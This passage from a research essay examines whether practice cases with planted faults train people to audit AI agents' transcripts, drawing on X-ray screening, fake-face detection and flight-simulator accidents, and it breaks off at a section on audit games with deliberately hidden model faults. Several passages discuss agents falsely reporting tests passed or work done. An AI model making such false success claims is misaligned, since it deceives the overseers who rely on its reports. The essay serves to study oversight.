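| Study | What the AI did | Case | Answer key | Test of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borckardt and colleagues | Played the patient | Study team | Study team | Study team, eight questions |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | Answered students' questions | Study team | Study team | Study team, seven questions |
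| Maimaris and colleagues | Wrote the case and played the patient | AI, checked by a specialist | AI, checked by a specialist | None |
| Simulated consultations | Played patient, doctor and examiner | Medical school | Medical school's criteria | None |

The trials that tested learning used cases, answer keys and tests written by people, while those in which the AI wrote the case and the key collected only opinions. The trials therefore support using a model to act out expert-written scenarios, but they provide almost no evidence about learning from scenarios that a model invents.

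A model that acts out a fixed script can still add or remove something important. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a model answered 547 questions about cases that the investigators had scripted, and 99.3% of its answers were appropriate. But 14.4% contained details that were not in the script, though experts found these details medically correct. In an audit scenario, an invented detail could create a second fault that is missing from the answer key, or supply an innocent explanation for the planted fault.

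*AI-simulated clinical consultations* (Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026) found other departures from real behaviour. Its simulated patients, played by the old GPT-3.5 model, changed their minds more easily than real people and talked about self-harm without the hesitation that doctors expect. When the same model played a doctor taking a teenager's history, it never asked about drugs or sexual relationships, both essential parts of the interview. The researchers blame safety training that steers models away from such subjects. A scenario generator with similar training might leave out the worst failures, or play an AI agent that admits its mistake as soon as a trainee asks about it. Trainees would then get no practice with an agent that keeps insisting its work is done.

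### Wrong lessons behind a good average

Suppose an AI tutor covers 100 topics and is wrong about five of them. On the 95 topics it teaches correctly, learners' scores rise from 60% to 70%. On the other five, scores fall to 28%, about what learners scored in the statistics experiment when the chatbot was wrong. The average across all 100 topics still rises to 67.9%, so the course looks like a success.

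A short final test could easily miss the damage. If researchers choose eight of the 100 topics at random, matching the number of questions in Borckardt and colleagues' knowledge test, the chance of including at least one of the five bad topics is about 35%. Any bad topic they include will get only one question, and a poor result on it will look like noise.

The trauma trial contains an example of this gap. In three of the 18 scenarios, none of the four teams with ChatGPT answered correctly, while between half and all of the other teams did. These scenarios concerned an operation to fix a broken shin bone, the complications of that operation, and when to open a patient's chest after inserting a drain. The quiz four weeks later had no questions on these subjects. It covered seven others, including chest drain placement and lower-leg anatomy.

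With only four teams on each side, chance could explain some of these differences. Gustafsson and colleagues did not keep the chatbot's answers, so it is unclear whether it misled the teams or only distracted them. Trained facilitators also gave feedback after every case and may have corrected the mistakes. Both groups remembered the course equally well, but that finding doesn't cover the subjects where they had differed most.

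*Effect of large language model assistance on undergraduate art history question-answering performance* reports a similar result from a trial in which a model helped art history students answer questions. The overall results were promising, but students with the model's help got one question, about the main material of China's earliest sculpture, wrong every time. Students without help got it wrong too, so the model may not have caused the error, but it failed to correct it. An average over the whole test would have hidden that failure.

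Li, Song and colleagues could measure the harm because they had chosen the errors themselves and knew which problems to look at. In an ordinary trial, somebody has to find the tutor's mistakes before writing questions about them. The LearnLM trial relied on its supervising tutors to find the mistakes, and they found five. Any misconception the tutors shared with the model would have passed into the lessons as a correct explanation, and the researchers would have had no reason to test for it.

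## Trials of training people to find planted faults

Auditors search for faults, some of them rare, and a tutoring trial can't show how well people search. Airport screeners do a similar job when they look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and several research teams have trained people to tell AI-made faces from real ones. In both kinds of training, trainers know the right answer for each practice image, so they can count misses and false alarms.

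### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many objects look very different in an X-ray image, so screeners have to learn what a gun or a bomb looks like inside a packed bag. They practise on computers before they start work and at intervals afterwards. Several studies have found that good detection depends on this training, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, and international regulations require it.

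Practice continues on the job through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener spots the weapon, the system immediately tells them it was planted, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

The planted weapons don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from their own airport. In 24% of the images, the weapon was visibly out of place, for example because it seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scene was implausible, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. About a third had at least one of these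 problems.

Despite these artefact cues, Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked realistic. But they didn't test whether practising on the images helps screeners find real weapons. They may also have overestimated how much screeners notice at work, since the raters had just spent an hour learning about the possible flaws. When asked simply whether an image looked artificial, the raters said yes for only 14% of images.

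An audit course could copy the method by planting a false claim in a real transcript. The transcript would keep its natural untidiness, but trainees might notice the edit. A planted "all tests passed" looks odd if the agent spends its next ten commands fixing a failed test. At the airport, 65% of the images with a weapon among loose items in a tray had a visible problem, compared with 8% of those with a weapon in a bag. An edit may likewise be harder to spot in a long, untidy transcript than in a short one.

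It is less clear how far screeners' skill extends to weapons they have never practised on. According to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, screeners remember objects from training and compare what they see with those memories. If so, practice on ordinary handguns should help less with a weapon that looks like nothing in the training set. This prediction is based on an explanation of how screeners work, not on a transfer test.

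A good score on planted weapons also doesn't guarantee good performance on real ones. Screeners at the airport in the realism study found 88% of the planted weapons, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. These figures come from different settings and aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat the 88% as a measure of security.

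### Why hits alone are misleading

When a searcher flags a case, it counts as a hit if the case is faulty and a false alarm if it is sound. Many European airports use the hit rate to decide which screeners must retrain, but screeners can raise it just by flagging more bags.

Suppose an audit trainee reads 200 practice transcripts, half of which contain a planted fault. Before the course, the trainee flags 60 of the 100 faulty transcripts and 20 of the 100 sound ones. The table compares two possible results of the course. The last two columns apply the same rates to 1,000 real transcripts, 10 of which contain the fault.

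| Trainee | Hits | False alarms | Correct on practice set | Faults found at work (of 10) | False alarms at work (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 20% | 70% | 6 | 198 |
| More skilled | 80% | 20% | 80% | 8 | 198 |
| Only more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 70% | 8 | 396 |

The suspicious auditor is no better than before training at telling faulty transcripts from sound ones. This auditor finds two more faults but also raises 198 more false alarms. Counting only hits would hide this, because the two trained auditors do equally well on that measure. The extra false alarms could still be worthwhile if a missed fault is very harmful, but a team could get the same result by telling auditors to flag anything doubtful.

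Psychologists separate the two changes with signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The trainee's sensitivity is 1.1 before the course. It rises to 1.7 if the trainee becomes more skilled, but stays at 1.1 if the trainee only becomes more suspicious. Suspicion changes a second measure, the criterion, which is how much evidence someone needs before flagging a case.

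### Why people miss rare faults

People's hit rates usually change between practice and work, but the table assumes they stay the same. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. Someone with these miss rates would find 93% of the faults in a practice set where half the cases are faulty, but only 70% in a job where faults are rare.

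In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Caruso and colleagues detected no difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results.

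The effect was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. If faults are rare, most of this feedback confirms that a case was sound, so people learn to expect no faults. Auditors seldom get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be smaller for them than in the laboratory.

Without feedback, people can drift the other way. In experiments where they sort borderline items one at a time, they start to count more items as targets when clear examples become rare. Deciding whether an agent has overstated its success is more like this kind of sorting than like looking for a gun. An auditor who moves from a course full of faults to mostly sound transcripts could therefore become too lenient or too strict.

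The prevalence effect matters more for rare kinds of fault, such as crediting information to the wrong source. False or unsupported claims in general are common in agents' reports, so an auditor looking for any of them will find plenty.

Planting extra faults among real cases may help people find faults, but not necessarily by improving their skill. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tested seven remedies, only one of which helped people find rare targets. That remedy inserted short bursts of cases with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people check each image.

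### Learning to spot AI-made faces

Several trials of people learning to recognise synthetic images report both hits and false alarms. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) taught about half of 184 participants to examine a face region by region and look for common flaws, while the others had a coffee break. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary people and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Their training was a five-minute course that pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, followed by ten practice faces with feedback.

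*A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues) tested 237 people before and after training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a half-hour lesson and tested them on pictures of whole scenes as well as faces.

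| Study | Hits, untrained | Hits, trained | False alarms, untrained | False alarms, trained | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman and colleagues | 58% | 79% | 22% | 37% | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary people | 31% | 51% | about the same | 49% | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | about the same | 37% | 0.0 to 0.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | 52% | 71% | 36% | 41% | 0.4 to 0.8 |
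| Kamali and colleagues | 78% | 86% | 36% | 33% | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Gray and colleagues reported the sensitivity figures for their study, and the other d′ values are rough calculations from group averages. The false-alarm rates for the Gray study come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

Rehman and colleagues' trainees behaved much like the suspicious trainee in the earlier example. Their hit rate was 21 percentage points higher than the untrained group's, but their false-alarm rate was also 15 points higher. Overall, they judged 71% of the images correctly, compared with 68% for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance.

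Training raised the hit rate of ordinary participants in Gray and colleagues' study by 20 points, but they still couldn't tell real faces from fake ones. Without training, they did worse than chance because the AI-made faces looked more real to them than the real ones, and training only brought them up to chance. The researchers also showed people two faces side by side and asked them to choose the fake, so being more suspicious of every face couldn't help. Trained ordinary participants were right 48% of the time, compared with 42% for untrained ones. Super-recognisers were right 64% of the time with training and 54% without it.

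The result for the intelligence analysts needs correcting. Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points, mainly because analysts became better at recognising real photographs. But half the analysts saw one set of images before training and another after it, and the other half saw them in reverse order. The 9-point figure is the difference between the two groups' improvements, which largely reflects one set being harder than the other. Comparing the same images before and after training gives a gain of between 5 and 6 points. After training, the share of AI-made images that analysts correctly identified rose by about 8 points, and the share of real photographs they mistook for AI-made ones fell by about 3, so most of the gain came from the AI-made images.

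The choice of real images may explain why suspicion grew in some trials and not in others. One of Chen and colleagues' three groups saw only AI-made faces during training. After a second session, this group's accuracy on real faces fell from 59% to 54%, while accuracy barely changed in the groups that also saw real faces. The analysts saw seven real photographs and 50 AI-made ones, but the real ones contained ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to show that an oddity doesn't prove an image is fake. An audit course could use honest transcripts with failed commands and clumsy wording for the same purpose.

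Some courses direct attention to the whole face instead of individual flaws. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a 15-to-20-minute course that teaches people to suspect well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces and polished images. In experiments with more than 600 people, the course helped them identify more AI faces and mistake fewer real faces for AI, and it still worked 20 days later. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught 45 people to look for similar qualities, and average accuracy nearly doubled. That gain is less impressive if people start below chance, as Gray and colleagues' participants did.

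Not all such gains last. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,112 people in which the best training improved detection of fake images by 13 points without making people distrust real ones. The improvement was gone two weeks later. Testing auditors only on the last day of a course could therefore make the course look much more effective than it is.

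### Images from a generator that trainees haven't seen

Someone who has learned to spot images from one generator by the marks it leaves may miss images from another that leaves different marks. Testing people on a generator that wasn't used in their training would reveal this problem, but most of these trials used the same kind of generator for training and testing. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, a face generator, for both. Rehman and colleagues used two kinds, but included examples of both in the training.

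Chen and colleagues come closest to a proper test. They trained people only on StyleGAN3 images, but half the AI-made faces in the test came from its predecessor, StyleGAN2. Hit rates rose from about 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3 and from 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2. False alarms also rose, so part of this gain came from people being more willing to call any face fake, but sensitivity improved by about 0.4 for both generators. The StyleGAN2 faces were harder from the start and people improved on them about as much, although Chen and colleagues interpret the lower scores on them as a failure to apply the new skill.

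This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the two generators belong to the same family and learned from the same collection of photographs. It is more like testing people on an earlier version of the same language model than on another company's model. The study also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much people would have improved through practice alone. Automatic detectors trained on one type of generator often miss images from a newer type, according to research cited by Kamali and colleagues, but this doesn't show that people fail in the same way.

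Training on general impressions might transfer better, because it doesn't depend on a particular flaw. But good proportions may be a trait of faces from the StyleGAN family, and a user could ask another generator for a crooked face. In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says her team still has to find out whether the training works on other AI-made faces.

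Auditors also have a different aim from these participants, who were meant to learn the signs of AI generation. An auditor needs to find false reports, and any sign that a practice transcript is artificial is a distraction. The face trials show that people can pick up a generator's marks in five minutes when a teacher points them out. In Chen and colleagues' study, even in a group that only compared real and AI-made faces, without any explanation of the flaws, 54% later named at least one flaw that the other groups had been taught. Audit trainees could pick up artefact cues just as easily without anyone intending it.

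### Planted bugs and natural bugs

In software, planted faults can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Pădurean and colleagues' students repaired planted bugs far more often than an AI model's own mistakes, and with much smaller edits. But planted bugs aren't always easy to find. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), human contractors reviewed code with inserted bugs. They took a median of 50 minutes per task and still caught far fewer of the bugs than the AI models did, partly because they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge the code required.

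One of those models, CriticGPT, had been trained on tampered code, which gave it an advantage on inserted bugs. Ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors, though, so this advantage can't explain the whole difference. The study also used naturally occurring bugs, but it tested how well models and untrained contractors review code, so it can't show whether practice on inserted bugs makes people better at finding natural ones.

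Planted faults make hits easy to count, but false alarms are harder to count. Real weapons are so rare in luggage that an airport can safely assume a bag without a planted one is harmless. An audit course can't assume the same of real transcripts, because false claims are far more common in them. If a trainee finds a real fault that isn't in the answer key, the course will count it as a false alarm and teach the trainee to ignore such faults. Someone therefore has to check each transcript for existing faults before planting any.

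Natural faults also include mistakes that nobody would think to plant. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment who tested for only one of the two possible angles didn't know that their geometry was incomplete. They couldn't have planted that bug without understanding the mistake. A scenario generator likewise can't plant faults that lie in its blind spots. It can still make such mistakes in its own work, but they will reach the answer key only if someone else finds them.

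## Flight simulators: experiments and accident investigations

Airlines have trained pilots on invented emergencies for decades. After a crash, investigators can compare what the pilots practised with what they did. The clearest case of practice going wrong is American Airlines Flight 587. On 12 November 2001, the Airbus A300-600 broke up shortly after leaving New York, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

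According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the aircraft was in a left turn when it met the wake of an airliner ahead. The wake would have rolled it about ten degrees further, which a modest turn of the control wheel could have corrected. The first officer, who was flying, also used the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. For about seven seconds he pushed the pedals as far as they would go, first one way and then the other. The aircraft swung further and further sideways until the force on the fin reached about twice the greatest load expected in service, and the fin broke off. If he had stopped at any point before that, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

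### An exercise with the controls switched off

American Airlines began developing a course on recovering from extreme positions in 1996, because loss of control had become the leading cause of accidents to large airliners. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet, warned them about its wake and then pressed a button. The simulated aircraft rolled about ten degrees one way and then rapidly the other way, usually until its wings were at or past vertical. The wheel and pedals had no effect until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. Pilots didn't know this, and instructors urged them to react quickly.

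The designers sensibly wanted pilots to practise recovering from a 90-degree bank, and a pilot with working controls might have stopped the roll long before that. But the shortcut misrepresented the aircraft. A pilot could wrongly learn that large control movements achieve little at first, and that any violent motion must come from the wake. In flight, the A300 responded at once to the first officer's wheel and pedals. The NTSB thinks he may have blamed the wake for motion he was causing himself, and pushed the opposite pedal to fight it.

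The exercise also exaggerated the danger of wake turbulence. Pilots' voluntary reports from 1988 to 1999 included only a few cases of it affecting an aircraft as large as an A300. The reported bank angle was usually 30 degrees or less and never more than 60, and pilots tend to overestimate bank angle. The NTSB knew of no accident in which wake turbulence had caused pilots to lose control of an aircraft that large.

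Pilots in the simulator couldn't feel the sideways force that builds when an airliner slides through the air at an angle. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists this among the course's faults. The exercise encouraged pilots to use the rudder in a violent manoeuvre without showing them the resulting loads.

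In December 2002, six pilots from the investigation tried the exercise. After a first attempt, they used four prescribed methods, ranging from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank for each method was between 104 and 107 degrees. Pilots therefore did about as well with full rudder as with none, and nothing in the result showed that full rudder could be dangerous in a real aircraft. A practice scenario for auditors would have the same flaw if its answer key gave every answer the same mark.

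### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It did not say that the simulator caused the crash, but it named two contributing factors, the design of the A300-600's rudder system followed by elements of American's course. The staff's draft had listed the course first, and two board members voted against reversing the order.

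The rudder system made it easier to use too much rudder by mistake. Its pedals needed less force than those of any other airliner the investigators compared, and at the speed Flight 587 was flying, they reached their limit after about 30% of the movement available on the ground. Pilots had not learned about this restriction, so the first officer could have thought he was using a third of the rudder when he was using all of it.

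His own habits also mattered. A captain who had flown with him in 1997 recalled that he responded to a minor wake with rapid, alternating, full rudder inputs, then insisted that American's course had taught him to do so. He had attended the classroom part that March but didn't do the simulator part until November, so the habit may have predated the exercise. The classroom lessons encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control a roll, but in a video of one class, the instructor recommends small, smooth inputs. Other pilots had also used the rudder before the course existed, in 11 of the 33 upsets examined in a 1995 study.

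Flight 587 may be a case of negative training, but nobody can be certain. The NTSB defines the term by comparison with no training at all, and we can't know how the first officer would have reacted without the course. The investigators wrote only that the exercise "could have caused" him to develop an exaggerated fear of wakes and unsuitable habits. The case shows in detail how a practice scenario can convey a false lesson, but not how often this happens or how much the lesson added to the risk.

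In May 1997, four years before the crash, American's managing director of flight operations technical wrote that he had "grave concerns" about the course. He warned that the simulators did not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour in some of the manoeuvres and would probably give pilots false confidence. The chief test pilot at Airbus wrote to colleagues that simulators were especially inaccurate when an aircraft was sliding sideways. In August, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly called the course excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder.

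American added warnings about the rudder to its training video but rejected some of the other advice. It continued to present the wake exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet until after the crash. Most of the objections concerned the rudder and the general limits of simulators, rather than the disabled controls. Outside review had still found part of the problem, but it failed to protect pilots because the airline was free to reject the advice.

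### Pilots who practised the wrong way out of a stall

American's exercise was unusual, but standard stall training contained a false lesson for much longer. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, and the plane loses height. For many years simulators couldn't reproduce a real stall, so airline pilots practised only the approach to one. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and NTSB investigator, explains in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that to pass, pilots had to respond to the stall warning by adding power and holding their altitude.

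In December 1996 the crew of an Airborne Express DC-8 deliberately stalled the aircraft on a test flight over Virginia. Both pilots left the nose high while the aircraft fell out of control, and all six people on board died. Cox writes that a senior manager had insisted that pilots recover the company's DC-8s from stalls by using power instead of lowering the nose. The company's old simulator, which could not reproduce the stall properly, reinforced this mistake in training.

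Cox had known the captain, a fellow former military pilot, and was sure he understood how to recover from a stall. If Cox was right, the captain's earlier knowledge did not stop him from following a rule that his employer and his practice both supported. But Cox is inferring what a colleague knew, and his account can't separate the simulator's influence from the manager's.

Cox sees the same training behind the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, in which the captain responded to a stall by repeatedly pulling the nose up. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, French investigators listed how pilots were trained for stalls and the design of the warning system among the causes of the Air France Flight 447 crash the same year.

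The FAA issued new guidance on stalls in 2012 and changed its training rules in 2013. Cox is convinced that these changes worked. He counts 20 stall accidents involving large jets and turboprops in the US between 1996 and 2008, and no accidents after 2009 caused by a US airline pilot mishandling a stall. But the run without accidents began three years before the new guidance, so better training can't explain all of it.

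### Practising an emergency in only one form

Accurate practice can also fail to prepare people if it is too predictable. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency appeared as it did in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

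Geven attributes this to routine drills leaving out the need to recognise the emergency. Similarly, an audit trainee who has read forty scenarios about tests that never ran may be good at confirming that particular lie but no better at noticing that something is wrong. But the experiment can't show that more varied practice would have helped, because all the pilots had trained in the usual way. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder.

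A Dutch experiment tested varied practice directly. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, unlike the jets they usually flew. In 14 short flights, they all practised the same kinds of failure, of one engine or of the rudder. Ten pilots knew what would fail and repeated each exercise several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures, varied the wind and the timing, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

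The final test combined the failures at an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost power, then the rudder lost most of its effect, and the pilots had to work out a way to land that they had never practised. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been varied landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice had been predictable. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

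During practice, the varied group had been slower to identify some of the failures. A training team that judged the two methods by practice results would probably have chosen the worse one. The amount of practice doesn't explain the difference, since both groups flew for about half an hour.

The benefit did not extend to every kind of surprise. In another test, the airspeed indicator began to give false readings, a problem neither group had practised, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how uneven engine power affects an aircraft, rather than a general skill of coping with the unexpected. Auditors who practise on many forms of false success reports may likewise get better at finding new forms of them, but no better at noticing an invented source.

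These results come from one small experiment. The researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance experience, so the assignment wasn't fully random, and they tested the pilots soon after the practice, in the same simulator. Still, the gap was large, and it matters for any course that uses cases from a language model, because models often repeat themselves.

### Whether flying past an alarm teaches pilots to ignore it

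The accidents suggest that one unrealistic feature can spoil an exercise. To practise recovering from a full stall, a pilot first has to fly into one, ignoring alarms that call for immediate action. Some flight instructors feared that this would teach pilots to react late. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this concern in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*

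Forty airline pilots took part, in two groups of 20. Pilots in one group slowed the aircraft themselves and flew on until they reached a set point in the developing stall. Pilots in the other group began with the simulator paused at that point and had to respond as soon as it started again. Both groups then faced an unexpected stall after a simulated take-off.

The pilots who had flown past the alarms reacted about as quickly as the others, taking an average of 2.4 seconds to lower the nose, compared with 2.5. They corrected the stall more gently than they had before training, which could mean better control or hesitation, and they felt more pressed for time. They also seemed somewhat better at telling stalls from other problems, though their overall lead in this recognition test could be due to chance. Four pilots in the other group, but none in theirs, mistook the shaking caused by flying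 too fast for a stall.

This result is good news for trainers, but it doesn't rule out harm. The study had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure negative training as the NTSB defines it. About a dozen exercises in one session may also be too few to change habits the pilots had built over an average of roughly 17 years. Landman and colleagues call the study exploratory because they compared many measures without correcting for the chance of a false positive.

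An audit instructor might face the same choice. To show trainees how an agent's small error grows, the instructor might tell them to read on past the first warning sign. This experiment gives some reason to think that trainees who know why they are doing so will not learn to ignore warnings. The pilots on American's course had no such explanation, because they didn't know that their controls were off.

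### Checking a simulator against the aircraft

Simulator makers normally have to match a simulator's response to the real aircraft's within set tolerances, rather than rely on whether the cockpit feels right to them. But when the FAA and its partners studied stall training, the US standard mainly covered behaviour up to the point where the stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A simulator could therefore meet the standard and still respond incorrectly beyond that point.

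The FAA's 2013 rule required airlines to train pilots in full stalls by early 2019, so simulators had to represent what happens after the stall warning. Flight-test data on full stalls can be difficult to obtain for some aircraft, so a committee of experts proposed substituting a model built from calculations, wind-tunnel measurements and the judgement of a pilot who had stalled the real aircraft. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues tested whether such a model would be good enough.

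The researchers used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to compare its original model with two main alternatives. One was the substitute, and the other was a model Boeing had built from data on hundreds of real stalls, which served as the standard for judging the others. A fourth version, which only test pilots flew, added random rolling to the original model.

Nine test pilots, eight of whom had stalled a 737, rated the four versions on 13 statements about how they compared with the aircraft. The ratings showed a statistically significant difference between versions on only one statement, about how hard pilots had to work to control rolling. The pilots disagreed widely. One said that the aircraft never rolls more than 10 to 15 degrees in a stall, while another recalled rolls of up to 90 degrees at high altitude. One pilot gave a version the lowest mark for usefulness in training, and another gave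 the same version six out of seven.

This is a reason not to have just one expert approve a set of practice cases. Each test pilot had direct experience of the real aircraft but had seen only some of what it could do. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing trainees both a typical stall and an extreme one, which avoids having to decide whose experience is right.

The main experiment split 45 airline pilots into three groups of 15, which trained on the original model, the substitute or Boeing's model. All the pilots then took a test on Boeing's model. Instructors' ratings and the number of times pilots stalled again while recovering did not differ significantly between the groups. In low-altitude stalls, average recovery time differed by 2.8 seconds between the group trained on the substitute and the group trained on Boeing's model. Most of the other comparisons also showed no clear effect.

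Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the substitute is a workable choice when flight data are unavailable, but their evidence is tentative. With 15 pilots in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences, and the researchers had not calculated how large an effect they could detect. Good instructors may also have made up for the weaknesses of the poorer models. The standard of truth was itself a simulation, and most of the test pilots thought the shaking in all the models was too weak, even after the team had more than doubled its strength.

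Before training, the 45 pilots also faced an unexpected stall, caused by a sudden 74-knot tailwind. Although they had just been briefed on the correct procedure, only ten followed it strictly, and only 19 kept pushing the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot told himself aloud to get the nose down while failing to do it. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to years of practising the old procedure. Surprise alone might have had a similar effect, and the study had no comparison group without the old training to test this.

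Pilots in this test did best on the original model because it was the easiest to fly. They rolled less and lost less height than pilots flying Boeing's model. An airline that had trained and tested its pilots on the original model would have overestimated their skill. An audit course could overestimate its trainees' skill in the same way if its scenario generator also writes the final test.

A validated simulator can still run a misleading exercise. American's manager of simulation engineering told investigators that the course's manoeuvres had stayed within the range of valid data and that the airline had not altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic figures. But the exercise overrode the controls and presented the result as the effect of a wake, which checking the aerodynamic figures could not have revealed. Similarly, an AI-written scenario can include a log that is accurate in every line,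 because it was made by running real commands, and still give trainees a false idea of which failures occur and why through the story around the log.

### Whether simpler devices are safer

After Flight 587, the NTSB concluded that cheaper equipment, such as simulators without motion or even plain computer displays, may be more suitable for making pilots aware of how upsets develop, because it is less likely to give them false information. Some trainers had told the board that advanced simulators shouldn't be used for this purpose at all, because their motion doesn't match the forces of a real upset.

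The argument is plausible because a pilot watching a diagram knows that it leaves out the forces, while a pilot in a moving simulator may mistake its motion for the real thing. But the NTSB only suggested that the FAA examine the possibility, and it reported no trial. There is also reason to doubt the argument, because many test pilots in the 737 study thought strong, realistic shaking was one of the most important things for a trainee to experience, and a plain display can't provide it.

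The DC-8 accident is another reason not to assume that simple simulators are safe. The company's simulator was old and limited, and its limits misled the pilots by letting them practise a recovery that would not work in the air. Cox observes that pilots usually learn to discount a simulator's imperfections but sometimes come to accept them as true. A simple device is probably safest when trainees can see what it leaves out, and most dangerous when it wrongly simulates the task they are practising.

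For auditors, the equivalent of a plain display might be a short extract from a real log with an explanation of the fault. Trainees would learn less about searching a long transcript than they would from a full invented session with an AI agent, but they would see fewer invented details that they could mistake for facts. A course could use extracts to explain kinds of failure and full sessions to practise searching transcripts for them.

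### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Engineers can measure how air flows over a wing, and the result will be the same next year, so Boeing could draw on years of flight tests when it built its new stall model. But an AI model's failures depend on its training, and a new release may remove some and introduce others. Scenarios that matched the audited model's failures in spring may be a poor match by autumn, even if nobody made a mistake in writing them. The people checking the scenarios also have no equivalent of a wind tunnel, so they have to find failures one at a time, and they can miss the same ones the scenario generator leaves out.

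Aviation has had shared blind spots too. Engineers designed airliners flying below a certain speed, known as the manoeuvring speed, to withstand a single full movement of one control, followed by a return to steady flight. The certification rules did not consider a pilot who pushed the rudder back and forth. Many pilots wrongly believed that no use of the controls could damage an airliner below this speed, and an FAA handbook contained much the same error. Flight 587 was below its manoeuvring speed when its fin broke off.

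Investigators found the error because an aircraft crashed and its flight recorder had stored the pedal movements. A failure missed in an AI audit may leave no such evidence. If an auditor accepts a false "Done", the developer may discover the problem weeks later, or never, and is unlikely to trace it back to a practice scenario. False lessons could therefore last longer in audit training than they did in aviation, where the old stall drill survived for many years despite accidents.

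In other ways auditors are better placed than pilots. The first officer of Flight 587 had seconds to act, and he could have followed a habit formed in a simulator before he had time to think. An auditor can usually reread a transcript, run a command again or ask a colleague. This should make a false lesson easier to correct, as long as the auditor has a reason to doubt it.

Auditors can also learn some things that will outlast a particular model. A scenario about an agent that pushes its work to the wrong copy of a project will lose much of its value once agents reliably check the destination. The habit of checking the claims in a report against the log will still be useful, just as the Dutch pilots' understanding of uneven engine power helped them land an aircraft with a combination of faults they had never faced.

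## Audit exercises and red-team courses for AI

Audit games are the closest thing AI auditing has to a flight simulator. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers run these games mainly to test auditing methods, but the games also show how well people audit, because the first team knows the right answer.

### Games with a hidden fault

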